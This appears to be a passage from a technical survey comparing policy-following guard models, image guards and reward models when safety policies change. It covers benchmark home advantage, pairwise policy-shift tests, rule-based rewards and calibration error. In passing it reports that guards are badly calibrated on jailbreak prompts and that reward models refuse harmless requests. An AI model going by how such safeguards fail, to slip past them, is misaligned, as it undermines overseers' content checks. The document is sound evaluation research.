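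The three outside models, which neither team trained, help show how much each guard benefits from being tested on its own team's benchmark. They average 82.5% on DynaBench and 76.9% on AdaptiveSafety. DynaGuard-8B is 2 points below that average on DynaBench, its own benchmark, and 13 points below on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard-4B is 12 points above the average on AdaptiveSafety, its own benchmark, and 11 points below on DynaBench. Each guard was therefore clearly worse than the outside average on the other team's benchmark. The comparison is approximate because each model was run once and the models used different input formats. The outside average on AdaptiveSafety would also be higher if Gemini had not produced 103 invalid outputs, which counted as errors.

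Both guards also raised far more false alarms on the other guard's benchmark. DynaGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 9% of the compliant items on DynaBench and 45% on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard-4B wrongly flagged 4% on AdaptiveSafety and 29% on DynaBench. Guards would make such errors if they had partly learned to recognise typical violations instead of applying the rules. But the benchmarks also differ in content (customer-service dialogues versus tool logs), so the false alarms alone can't prove that the guards were ignoring the policy.

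Feng and colleagues kept related variants in the same split and did not use the test set to train the model or choose a version of it. A home advantage can still arise because training and test data made by the same team tend to share sources, writing style and conventions about what counts as a violation. In AdaptiveSafety, for example, if a log includes an agent's actions, the guard must judge the agent and not the user, so a malicious request isn't a violation by itself. AdaGuard's training used this convention throughout, but DynaGuard's did not.

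Other guards show the same pattern. *UniGuard* reports that PolicyGuard-4B had an F1 of 87.6% on PolicyGuardBench, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.2. PolicyGuardBench tests guards on web agents' actions and comes from the same paper as PolicyGuard-4B. On ATBench, another set of agent logs, PolicyGuard-4B's F1 was only 7.1%. AgentDoG-4B scored highest there, and its developers include several of the people who wrote ATBench. LPG's accuracy on GuardSet-X was 96.85%, about 15 points above DynaGuard-8B's, but LPG's training data included 7,491 GuardSet-X records. A benchmark written by a guard's own developers mainly measures how the guard performs on data like its training data, so results on other teams' benchmarks are more useful to an operator with a different kind of policy.

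AdaptiveSafety contains changed-policy variants, but Feng and colleagues report accuracy over all items rather than the share of pairs a guard gets right. Each policy has its own rule identifiers, so the nearest substitute is whether the guard lists the right rules. According to their figures, AdaGuard-4B detected 413 of the 500 violations on AdaptiveSafety but listed the violated rules exactly for only 286. The list was wrong, incomplete or out of order for 31% of the violations it detected, compared with 23% on DynaBench. Some of these errors are minor omissions, but a guard that cites the wrong rule may have reached the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the policy.

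Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 2.25% of DynaBench's violations, or 6 of 267. It received the policy as context but kept its fixed taxonomy, which would explain why it flagged almost none of the dialogues that violated business rules. Its overall accuracy was still 51.93%, because just over half of the dialogues are compliant.

Feng and colleagues report an F1 of 3.66% on DynaBench for the 4-billion-parameter version, while *UniGuard* reports 70.41%. The two teams must have prompted the model or converted its labels differently. Until someone identifies the difference, neither figure reliably shows how the model handles written policies.

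### Does adding policies to the training data help?

UniGuard, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, has no operator-written policies in its main training data. Its developers took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote them as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs. In one experiment, they added examples based on policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set.

| Benchmark | F1 without added policies (%) | F1 with added policies (%) |
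|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| ATBench | 66.40 | 66.54 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 |

The lack of improvement on ATBench is unsurprising, because it doesn't require a guard to apply a new policy. DynaBench does, yet F1 rose by only 0.4 points. The added policies seem to have taught UniGuard more about PolicyGuardBench's rules than about how to read rules in general. However, those policies all came from one domain, and training on 40,000 varied policies, as DynaGuard did, might have helped more.

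Before any training on operators' policies, UniGuard's F1 on DynaBench was within a point of DynaGuard-4B's 75.50% in the same comparison. UniGuard may have inherited some ability to follow instructions from the model it started from. But a guard that flagged every dialogue would have an F1 of 66% on DynaBench, so an F1 of 75% is weak evidence that a guard applies the rules.

### Evidence from image guards

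Two studies of image guards use designs that are rare in research on text guards. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained a model on one policy at a time and tested it on five. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, pairs unsafe images with versions edited to remove the harmful part, such as by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled the same images under five policies. These range from L1, which allows every image, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe.

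The table gives F1 in per cent, except for L1, where it gives accuracy because L1 has no unsafe images. The first row is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, before guard training.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
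| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The guard trained on policy L1 called everything safe, but this proves little because every training label was "safe". Training on L5 is a fairer test. Supervised training on L5 raised F1 on that policy by 14 points, while accuracy on L1 fell by 7 points and F1 on L2 by 1. Piao and colleagues call these drops severe, but the L1 percentages imply a test set of about 118 images, so the drop there is eight images. F1 on L3 and L4 rose slightly. Reinforcement learning changed the other scores less, but its gain on L5 was also much smaller. The paper describes training on all five policies but gives results for only three.

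Before training, the model flagged more than half of the images under L1, a policy that made none of them unsafe. Supervised training on L4 reduced this to 37%, but also lowered F1 on the stricter L5 by 12 points. The model seems to have become more lenient in general rather than better at applying the policy.

PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark from *PolicyShiftGuard*, comes closer to a full counterfactual test. It has 2,000 test items but only 265 images, and 262 of them appear both with policies that allow them and with policies that block them. Three vision-language models recorded what each image showed, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned those facts into labels, so when an image's label changes, it is because of a known change in the policy.

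Its Policy Shift Score uses pairs of items with the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts. A guard gets credit for a pair only if it judges both items correctly. The figures below are averages over the two halves of the benchmark, one of which uses 12 held-out policies.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
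| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The first three models do far worse on pairs than random guessing, so they must usually give an image the same verdict under both policies. This is hard to see from GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 of 59.2%, because flagging many images can raise F1. Its accuracy of 52.2% is a better indication of the problem. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B is one of the guards that Piao and colleagues trained specifically to adapt to different policies.

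PolicyShiftGuard-7B's Policy Shift Score on the held-out policies alone was 70.4%, almost as high as its average. This result again comes from its developers' own benchmark. The developers also tested it on SafeEditBench, which they did not write, and it scored 61.7%, compared with 48.7% for the model it started from and 45.6% for SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B.

Much of the improvement seems to come from training directly on pairs. For an image that one policy blocks and another permits, PolicyShiftGuard's loss includes the term

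max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

where s is the model's score for the "unsafe" verdict and m is a required margin. The term is zero once the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least m. It resembles a reward model's ranking loss, except that it compares two policies for the same content instead of two responses to the same prompt. Without this term, the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%, even though it still trained on the extra examples. That was lower than the 72.9% it had reached before this stage of training began.

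In the first training stage, varying the order and identifiers of the policies raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its Policy Shift Score on held-out policies by 9.7 points. A guard can therefore become less dependent on where a rule appears without getting better at applying new rules.

The results on reasoning in *PolicyShiftGuard* only partly match LPG's. Reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of an untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 4.4% to 17.8%, much as it raised Qwen3-4B's flip rate in the text test. But the paper's own 7B model had an average F1 12.3 points lower when trained to reason first than when trained to answer directly. Reasoning may help most when a model hasn't been directly trained to change its verdict with the policy.

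These results support the same concern about text guards, because image guards also receive their policies as text and usually build on a language model. The deletion test suggests that text guards can also keep a verdict after the rule behind it is removed. However, the effect is unlikely to be the same size in text guards. An image guard that fails to detect a cannabis leaf will pass the picture under both policies, and the Policy Shift Score will count this vision failure as a failure to follow the policy. A text guard has no comparable difficulty detecting the words "no more than 4 grams in 24 hours". On the other hand, PolicyShiftBench's policies are structured and mostly in English, and a text guard given a long, loosely written rulebook could be less able to identify the relevant rule.

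## Reward models under new safety definitions

Most reward models don't receive a safety policy as input, whereas a policy-conditioned guard does, though it may fail to apply a new one. A scalar reward model, which returns a single number for each response, gets its definition of safety mainly from its annotators' choices. When the policy changes, some of those choices no longer match it.

### Which old preferences become wrong

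Suppose a developer has a reward model for the pharmacy's assistant and now needs one for the children's homework helper. The new policy affects only some of the old training pairs.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Label under the homework helper's policy |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | Declines and suggests asking a pharmacist | Wrong, because the order reverses |
| States the correct dose | States a dangerous dose | Order may stand, but both responses break the policy |
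| Declines kindly | Declines with a lecture | Still right |
| Explains photosynthesis clearly | Explains photosynthesis badly | Still right |

The developer has to find and reverse the pairs in the first row, because adding new pairs to the old ones is not enough. If the old data has 900 pairs in which a response giving the dose was chosen over a refusal, and the developer adds 100 in which the refusal was chosen, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the dose response a 90% chance of being preferred. The model then scores the wrong response 2.2 points higher than the refusal. Even with 900 new pairs, the two responses would score equally.

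The old data may also lack the responses that would rank highest under the new policy. A good answer for a child might explain what paracetamol does, leave out the dose and suggest asking a parent. The pharmacy had no reason to collect answers like that, so the developer must produce them before annotators can rank them.

Some policy changes affect a reward model but not a guard model. Mu and colleagues distinguish a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, from a behaviour policy, which specifies whether the language model should comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with more care. If a developer decides that people who mention self-harm should get an empathetic refusal instead of a brief one, the reward model must now rank the empathetic refusal higher, but a guard that labels both harmless refusals safe needs no change.

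Training experiments confirm how much the preference data matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public datasets, Tulu with 270,000 preference pairs and Skywork with 80,000. For each of five base models, the best Skywork-trained version scored 5 to 9 points higher on safety than the best Tulu-trained version. A developer who chooses a public dataset therefore also adopts its definition of safety, usually without a written policy to check it against.

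### What the safety benchmarks measure

RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and five of its tasks concern safety. Small models now do well on the safety tasks. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan et al., 2026) reports a safety score of 93.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

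Malik and colleagues built the successor, RewardBench 2, to be harder. Its safety subset has 450 prompts. For each one, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a language model should decline in whole or in part. In one item, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct response refuses and warns of infection, and the other three give instructions.

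| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Scalar reward model | 96.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 96.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General model used as a judge | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model used as a judge | 88.1 |
| RM-OPD (from Qwen2.5-7B) | Generative reward model | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model used as a judge | 69.8 |

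The first four scores come from Malik and colleagues and the last two from Su and colleagues. A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives its preference. The gap between the scalar models and the large general models may be smaller than it looks, because the safety filters on commercial models can block some test prompts.

A reward model that merely favoured refusals would score close to 100% on this subset because, according to Malik and colleagues, the correct response in each item declines at least part of the request while the other three comply. The same model would get every dosing pair wrong under the pharmacy's policy.

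Malik and colleagues also wanted to avoid taking sides in current debates about how models should behave, so they left out four of CoCoNot's categories: subjective matters, underspecified questions, requests outside a model's modality (such as images for a text model), and requests that treat the model as a person. Few of these concern harm, so omitting them still leaves room for disagreement about safety. For example, a site for tattoo hobbyists could reasonably reverse the label on the tattoo gun.

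Still, most developers seem to agree on the remaining cases. Recent language models nearly always declined the requests that CoCoNot says they should decline, so Malik and colleagues had to get many of the wrong responses by using deliberately unsafe models or jailbreaks. The subset therefore measures agreement with shared judgments. It can't measure transfer to a new policy because the input doesn't include a policy and the correct answer to each request never changes.

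### Fragile confidence on safety

A reward model can rank a pair of responses correctly by a narrow margin. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) tested how well that margin survives changes that should not affect the preference. It used RM-Bench, which pairs subtly different responses from the same language model. The benchmark has one safety subset on requests that a model should accept and another on requests it should refuse.

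For each pair of responses, Zang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred response as the reward model's confidence. They then alter the prompt or the responses in one of ten ways and recalculate the confidence. Changes to prompts include typing errors and a stray web link, and changes to responses include synonyms, translation and Markdown formatting. If the preferred response's lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.5, confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.82, but pairwise accuracy stays the same.

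The effect size is the mean loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To see whether a loss could be due to chance, Zang and colleagues randomly flip the signs of the individual losses many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. They also correct for testing ten kinds of change, since each test could produce a false positive.

In a test of 26 reward models, translating the responses in the chat subset significantly reduced the confidence of 22, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. The models' confidence held up well on mathematics and code but was much more fragile on chat and on both safety subsets. For example, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a scalar model, was stable on code but vulnerable on safety.

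None of these alterations changes the policy, so the results show how reward models handle new content, not a new policy boundary. Some of the loss may be reasonable, since a synonym can make a response worse and a model may be weaker in the second language. The results still matter to a developer collecting preference pairs for a new policy, because if the preferred refusals all share a style, the reward model may learn that style and become less confident when the same refusal is worded differently.

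Zang and colleagues found evidence that this fragility affects training. They trained language models with five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, using each in clean and altered conditions. As the reward model's risk rose, the language model trained in altered conditions did worse against its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The experiment covered only chat, and choosing reward models from the two extremes probably strengthened the correlation.

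### Rule-Based Rewards: a separate safety score

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI avoid retraining the reward model by keeping the safety rules outside it. They start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, using data without requests for unsafe content, and add a second score that depends on the policy.

To calculate that score, they break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A language model called the grader receives each proposition with a description of the policy, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature. They also use rules to sort combinations of propositions into classes such as ideal and unacceptable, and the probability of each class is another feature. For example, when a request calls for a brief refusal, refusing without judgmental language is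 ideal and complying is unacceptable.

For prompt p and response c, the total reward is

R(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where R_help is the helpfulness score, each φ is a feature and each w is a weight. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of response the policy calls for. Mu and colleagues fit the weights on synthetic comparisons. For a prompt that calls for refusal, a language model writes one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content, so the developers know the right order in advance.

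A simplified version for the homework helper could have a single feature, the probability that the response states a dose. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3.0 to an answer with the dose and 1.0 to a refusal, and the grader's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. With a weight of −4 on the feature, the totals are −0.8 and 0.8, so the refusal scores higher. For the pharmacy, the developer sets the weight to zero, and the answer with the dose scores higher, 3.0 to 1.0.

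This depends on an accurate grader. If the grader gave the dose answer a probability of 0.4, that answer's total would be 1.4 and the forbidden answer would score higher. Mu and colleagues tuned the grader's prompts on 518 responses they had labelled by hand. On those responses, their largest grader classified 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next size down and 43.8% for the smallest.

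If a policy change moves dosing questions from "comply" to "refuse with care", the developer can reassign them and may be able to reuse the existing propositions and weights. A new requirement, such as telling children to ask a parent, needs a new proposition, a prompt for the grader, some hand-labelled responses and newly fitted weights. In both cases the developer must retrain the language model, but annotators don't have to rank new pairs and the helpfulness model doesn't change.

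Mu and colleagues assume that the developer already has a moderation model to find and categorize the safety-related prompts for training. If that model has no category for medicines, the developer has to add one before the new rule can have any effect, so updating the reward may require updating a guard first.

In the main result, the model trained with rules scored an F1 of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the one trained on human safety preferences. This F1 combines the safety and usefulness of the model's responses, so it isn't comparable with a guard model's F1. The two models were similarly safe, but the one trained on human preferences refused many more harmless requests. A model trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, only 1.3 points below the one trained with rules. The comparison used one simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so it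 shows only that the rules work under a fixed policy. The argument that they are easy to update is based on the method's design.

### RAMO: rules that label the training pairs

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) use rules earlier in the process, to decide which response in each training pair is better. They generated 400 safety rules with GPT-4 and kept the 100 that differed most from one another. They choose five rules for each pair, because applying all 100 would be slow and most would be irrelevant.

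A language model rates both responses from 0 to 1 on each of 100 rules. The method then chooses five rules, favouring those on which the two ratings differ most, with a bonus for rules whose text is similar to the prompt. The response with the higher average rating on these five is labelled as preferred. A classifier, the Rule Adapter, learns to pick the rules directly, so that not every pair has to be rated on all 100. RAMO, an ordinary scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, is then trained on the labelled pairs.

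Li, Gao and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that choosing the rules on which a pair's two responses differ most gives the most information about the hidden correct preference. One assumption is that each pair has a single correct preference, but the paracetamol pair has a different one under each policy. Large differences can't show which rules an operator has adopted, so the pool of rules has to match the operator's policy.

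Averaging also makes absolute prohibitions hard to express. Suppose one chosen rule bans dosing advice and the other four concern accurate and complete health information. An answer that gives a dose scores 0.1 on the ban and 0.9 on each of the other rules, for an average of 0.74. A refusal scores 1.0 on the ban and 0.6 on each of the others, for an average of 0.68, so the forbidden answer is preferred.

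After a policy change, the developer would have to edit the rule pool, rate the pairs again, retrain the Rule Adapter, relabel the data, and then retrain both the reward model and the language model. RAMO avoids the human ranking but none of the training, because the finished reward model doesn't take rules as input and the safety definition is stored in its weights.

RAMO had the highest safety score on RewardBench's leaderboard on 25 January 2025, ahead of more than 160 models, some of them far larger. This is good evidence that chosen rules can produce useful labels. But RewardBench's own labels are fixed, so the result is weak evidence of how well RAMO would adapt to a different pool of rules.

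### RewardAnything: principles in the input

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a principle-following reward model from Qwen3-8B. Given a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, the model writes its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them all. Ranking ten responses takes one call, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, used 150 for training and held out 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. They trained the model with GRPO on about 4,000 examples, rewarding outputs that matched reference scores and rankings. They penalized mistakes more heavily when the responses differed widely in quality than when they were similar.

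Yu and colleagues built RABench from RewardBench prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Ten language models wrote responses intended to follow a given principle, and four large models scored and ranked them. An algorithm combined these judgments into one ranking per item. Two people checked the rankings and agreed on 89% of items. Yu and colleagues kept an item only if both accepted its ranking, which left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

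The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Model | All prompts | Code prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (scalar) | 71.4 | 64.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 71.3 | 69.2 | 77.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | 63.0 | 60.3 | 67.6 |

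RewardAnything nearly matched GPT-4.1, which had an advantage because it was one of the four models that produced the reference rankings. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 10 points on principles that weren't in its training data. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn to apply new written criteria.

It is much weaker evidence about safety policies. Yu and colleagues sort their principles into content, structure, tone, logic and style, with no category for safety. They don't list the 50 held-out principles, so the number that concern safety is unknown and could be zero. "Safety" in the table refers to the subject of the prompt, not the rule the model has to apply.

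In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. RewardAnything gave 1 out of 5 to a serious refusal that suggested legal alternatives, and 2 to a response that opened playfully and then began listing tools for the theft. Under almost any safety policy, the refusal should have scored higher. RewardAnything's separate ranking did place the refusal above the theft response, contradicting its scores.

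The scalar models' results also suggest that the safety prompts were an easy test of following principles. FsfairX, which was not trained to follow principles, came within 2 points of RewardAnything on safety prompts but was nearly 18 points behind on code. On safety prompts, the response that best followed the principle was probably often the one FsfairX would have preferred anyway. The principles still had some effect, since RewardAnything's accuracy on these prompts fell from 84.4% to 75.6% when Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing. Without written reasoning, its accuracy fell to 77.4%, about the same as the untrained model's.

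RABench also doesn't show whether RewardAnything reverses its ranking of the same two responses when the principle reverses, because the language models wrote new responses for each principle.

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the responses fixed and varied the principle. They used RM-Bench's hard pairs, which set a correct, concise response against a wrong but detailed one. Accuracy was 82.5% when the principle said to consider only correctness, and notably lower when it gave length equal weight. An unranked list of desirable qualities sometimes did worse than the vague instruction to prefer good responses. The quality of the written principle clearly matters, though this experiment tested correctness and length rather than safety.

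Yu and colleagues tested a written safety principle more directly by using RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B. Under this principle, which was not among the 200, the language model should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing harmless requests. Training used 2,000 prompts and no preference pairs. On XSTest, the trained model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than both the original Qwen3-8B and a version trained with a Skywork reward model. It still refused most harmful prompts, and more of its refusals were constructive.

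The comparison with Skywork may be unfair, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models work worse in PPO training when they come from a different model family than the model being trained. When they trained a Tulu model, reward models built from Llama led to average scores of 54.5 to 56.4 on general tasks, while reward models built from Tulu led to about 60 despite lower benchmark scores. RewardAnything shares its origin with the Qwen3-8B model it was used to train, while the Skywork model that had the top safety score in Yu and colleagues' results comes from Llama. Some of RewardAnything's advantage could therefore come from this match and not from the principle.

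A policy change requires the least work with this design. The developer edits the principle, checks that the ranking follows it and trains the language model again. But part of the safety definition stays fixed. RewardAnything's standard instructions put the principle above general preferences and add that the model should not endorse harmful content. They don't define "harmful", so a policy that permits graphic violence in fiction might conflict with what the model learned to treat as harmful in earlier training.

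### RM-OPD: criteria for the teacher only

RM-OPD, published in October 2026, also uses written safety criteria, but the finished reward model is not given them. Su and colleagues first train three teachers from the same base model, one each for mathematics, code and safety. A student model then writes critiques of response pairs. The teacher for the pair's subject calculates the probability it would have given each word of the critique, and training makes a word more likely if that probability is higher than the student's.

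The teacher's input can include criteria for its subject, which for safety cover both harmful assistance and needless refusal. The student learns to write critiques as if it had these criteria, then judges without them at deployment. A new policy would therefore require new criteria and another round of distillation. The developer might also have to retrain the safety teacher, because its weights still reflect the old preference pairs.

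Adding the criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points across 12 benchmark subsets, with the largest gain in safety. The critiques also grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens on average, so longer reasoning may account for part of the improvement. All of these benchmarks use fixed labels, and none tests whether changing the criteria changes the judgments.

Su and colleagues also found that retraining a reward model on one subject can lower its accuracy on others, which is a risk for any reward model that covers several subjects. When they trained a base model only on mathematics, its RewardBench safety accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding safety data to ordinary mixed training on mathematics and code lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 1.0 point under RM-OPD. A developer who retrains a reward model for a new safety definition should therefore also check its accuracy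 on other subjects.

### Has the reward model become a guard?

A generative reward model with a policy in its input looks much like a policy-conditioned guard that ranks responses instead of labelling them. DynaGuard-8B, one version of GSPR and RewardAnything all started as Qwen3-8B, learned to write reasoning before judging, and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded agreement with reference judgments. Advice on writing the rules is also similar. OpenAI tells policy writers to say which rule applies when two conflict, and Yu and colleagues found that principles with explicit priorities worked best.

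Guard labels and preference rankings still record different things. Under the homework helper's policy, a curt refusal and a kind one are both safe, so the guard labels them the same. A developer training a language model needs to prefer one over the other, and has to add criteria for tone and helpfulness to do so. If every available response states a dose, a ranking puts one first even though a guard should reject them all.

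RewardAnything's scores from 1 to 5 don't fully close this gap. A score of 1 covers both poor adherence to the principle and outright contradiction of it, so it doesn't single out violations. The model is also instructed to use the full range when responses differ substantially in quality. The same answer could therefore get a 4 beside weak responses and a 2 beside strong ones, but a guard's verdict on the paracetamol answer should not depend on the other responses.

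A guard model also has to judge live traffic quickly, while a reward model runs during training and has time to write a critique of more than 4,000 tokens. An edited guard policy takes effect with the next message, but after an edit to a reward model's principle, the language model has to be trained again, even if the reward model reads the principle from its input.

These reward models therefore apply written rules as guards do, but one can't replace the other without further work. The similarity is also a reason for caution about RewardAnything's results on new principles. DynaGuard-8B did well on its own benchmark's unseen policies, yet it changed its verdict only 36% of the time when researchers deleted the violated rules. A similar test for a reward model would check whether it reverses its ranking of the response that states the dose and the one that declines when researchers swap the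 pharmacy's policy for the homework helper's.

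## Calibration and thresholds when the policy changes

After a policy change, an operator may hope to keep the old model and adjust its scores, which takes far less work than retraining. This works when the new policy is a stricter or more lenient version of the old one, or when the same policy is applied to a different mix of traffic. It fails when the new policy permits one item but bars another that the model scores as safer.

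### What calibration measures

A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict. For example, a guard that assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 calls the item safe with a confidence of 0.8. Out of 100 verdicts with that confidence, about 80 should be correct.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N verdicts into bins by confidence and calculate

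ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Here is an example with 100 verdicts and three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
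| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.13, or 13%. This guard is overconfident, and most of the error comes from its most confident verdicts.

With calibrated probabilities, an operator can derive a threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If letting a violation through is nine times as bad as blocking a permitted reply, an item with probability p of being unsafe has an expected loss of 9p when allowed and 1 − p when blocked. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the operator should block anything above that.

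A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful. If 10% of traffic violates the policy, a guard that gives every item a 0.1 probability of being unsafe has an ECE of zero and catches nothing.

Like F1, ECE depends on the policy behind the labels. Suppose a guard built for the homework helper judges 1,000 replies, each with a confidence of 0.95, and gets 950 right, so its ECE is zero. Those 950 include 100 dosing answers that it flagged. Under the pharmacy's policy, those 100 verdicts are wrong, so accuracy falls to 0.85 and ECE rises to 0.10, although the guard's output is the same.

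A reward model's probability, given by the Bradley-Terry formula, is the chance that annotators prefer response a to response b. It can be calibrated too, in which case annotators should prefer the first response in about 80 of 100 pairs with a probability of 0.8. But it provides no cut-off between safe and unsafe. Suppose two responses state the paracetamol dose, one clearly and one confusingly, and the reward model correctly gives the clear one a 0.9 chance of being preferred. The pharmacy's policy permits both responses and the homework helper's bars both, yet 0.9 may be the right probability in either case. The responses' separate scores don't provide a cut-off either, because a pairwise loss doesn't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores.

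### Overconfident guards

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of guard calibration. It covered nine guards and 12 public benchmarks, with all labels reduced to safe and unsafe. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge, which judges only responses. An ECE above 10% usually counts as poor.

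Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that guards in general are overconfident, though in their appendix they exempt MD-Judge and both versions of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard. The Llama Guard models mostly erred by labelling unsafe content as safe. On WildGuard's test prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of safe ones.

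Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. The six guards that can judge prompts had an average ECE of 51% on a set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench. On responses to the same prompts, all nine guards averaged 20%. WildGuard's ECE on the jailbreak prompts was 34.9%, even though its F1 was 92.8%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do. The make-up of the test set probably also matters. HarmBench collects requests meant to elicit harmful output, so nearly all of its prompts should count as unsafe. Nearly every "unsafe" verdict is therefore correct, and a verdict given with a confidence of 0.7 adds to the expected calibration error (ECE) because the confidence should have been close to 1.0. A guard that is well calibrated on ordinary traffic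 could still look poorly calibrated on HarmBench.

ECE also varied with the language model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on Llama 2's responses to jailbreaks and 49.4% on Solar's. Each model contributed only 33 to 69 responses. Small samples inflate ECE, because the accuracy of three or four verdicts in a bin rarely matches their average confidence, but this is unlikely to account for a 39-point gap. On GPT-4's responses, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0%, because the attacks had failed and the guards had only clear refusals to judge.

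Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from disagreement about policy. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.0% on prompts from Aegis and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard's definition of harm matches the Aegis labels well but is too strict for OpenAI's. When a guard confidently applies one policy and the labels follow another, their disagreements count as calibration error.

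### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling divides a guard's logits by a positive number T, the temperature:

P(unsafe) = σ((u − s) / T)

A logit difference of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90 without temperature scaling and 0.75 with a temperature of T = 2. Temperatures above 1 move every probability towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples.

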